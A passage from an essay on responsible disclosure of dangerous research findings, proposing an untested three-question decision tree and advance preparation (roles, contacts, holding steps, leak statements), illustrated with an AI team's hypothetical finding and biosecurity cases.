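None of these trials involved a decision about dual-use research, and the RAND group doesn't report how well its questions work under time pressure. An institute could test this more directly by giving research teams an invented finding and two hours to respond, and giving half the teams a checklist. The institute couldn't score the decisions as right or wrong, because experts would disagree about them, but it could count how many teams forgot to ask whether anyone could fix the weakness the finding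 exposed.

Dryver's study suggests another way to test checklists. In his emergency department, a nurse records which actions the team takes only because of the checklist. Specialists then judge whether each action was appropriate, without knowing whether it came before or after the team used the checklist. Biosecurity or AI-safety specialists could judge a research team's actions in the same way, which would also show whether a checklist prompts pointless actions.

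### Three questions for the AI team

The following tree is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

1. Could the harm be grave and irreversible? If clearly not, **publish**. If it could, or nobody knows, continue.
2. Is anyone already using the finding to do harm? If so, **warn now**. Tell the people at risk how to protect themselves, and leave out anything that would help more attackers. If not, continue.
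3. Could a defender do something useful with a private warning? If so, **disclose in coordination**, with an agreed date for publication. If not, **hold until a set date**, then start again at the first question.

The AI team can't rule out grave and irreversible harm, so it goes on to the second question. The rival may have the method, but the team knows of nobody who is using it to do harm. The third question is the hardest. One possible defender is a regulator who decides which models need scrutiny based on compute and could lower the compute threshold.

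If the team can name such a person and say what they would do with a few weeks' warning, it should disclose the method to that person and agree on a publication date. Otherwise it should withhold the method, perhaps for six weeks or until the rival publishes, whichever comes first. Either way, it would not submit the paper in nine days. If the method turns out to be harmless, the team will have missed a conference unnecessarily.

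The tree gives sensible advice in some of the earlier cases. For the gaps in DNA screening, it recommends coordinated disclosure, which Microsoft's team chose. For the H5N1 papers, it leads to the question the board's members disagreed about, which was whether health officials could use the information. This is weak evidence for the tree, because anyone who writes a tree after the events can make it fit them.

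It also gives some bad advice. A flaw in an office program may do only modest damage, so the first question leads the finder to publish immediately, even though the supplier could fix it within weeks. Someone who finds a software flaw should instead go to a coordinator, who can use the SSVC tree.

The most dangerous mistake is a wrong "no" to the first question, because it leads straight to publication. If one person decides alone and makes this mistake with 10% of dangerous findings, the team will publish that 10%. If two people answer separately and the team publishes only when both say no, the figure falls to 1%, provided their mistakes are independent. Adding a second person also delays more harmless findings. If each person wrongly answers yes for 10% of these, the share that the team delays rises from 10% to 19%. The second person should come from outside the team, since colleagues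 who want the same paper published are likely to make the same mistake.

### What to settle beforehand

Much of what a team needs in a hurry is the same whatever it finds, so an institution can prepare before anyone has a discovery to protect:

- **Roles.** Name the person who decides, a deputy for when that person is away, and someone to read the questions aloud.
- **Contacts.** List people who could repair a weakness, judge a danger or speak for the institution, with a secure way to reach each of them.
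- **Holding steps.** Stop sharing drafts and code, write down who knows, and publish a hash if credit is at stake.
- **A statement for a leak.** Draft a few sentences that confirm nothing dangerous and tell people whom to contact.

Dryver and colleagues cite a simulation in which teams carried out every critical step only when a particular member read the list aloud. In a research group, this reader could be an administrator with no stake in the paper.

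Contacts are harder to find after a discovery than before it. If the AI team asks a stranger for advice this week, the question may reveal the finding, whereas a year earlier it would have sounded like ordinary planning. The team could also have checked then that the person was willing to keep a secret and able to act on a warning. The fission physicists of 1939 had not arranged contacts in advance, and their proposal reached Paris too late.

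Holding steps should be reversible and quick enough for one person to take without permission. Pausing an upload for 48 hours rarely does much harm, and it gives the team time to find out whether the deadline is real. But if attackers are already using a weakness, every hour without a warning may do harm, so the institution should decide in advance who may issue one if the usual decision-maker can't be reached. Conjecture refuses to speed up its process for short-lived opportunities, which protects its staff from false urgency but would be a poor rule during an attack.

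The benefits of preparation also fade. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a hospital study in which the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% after team training, then rose to 1.5% a year later. The rise could be due to chance, but people change jobs and forget procedures they seldom use. An institution could rehearse once a year with an invented discovery and call every number on the contact list during the rehearsal.
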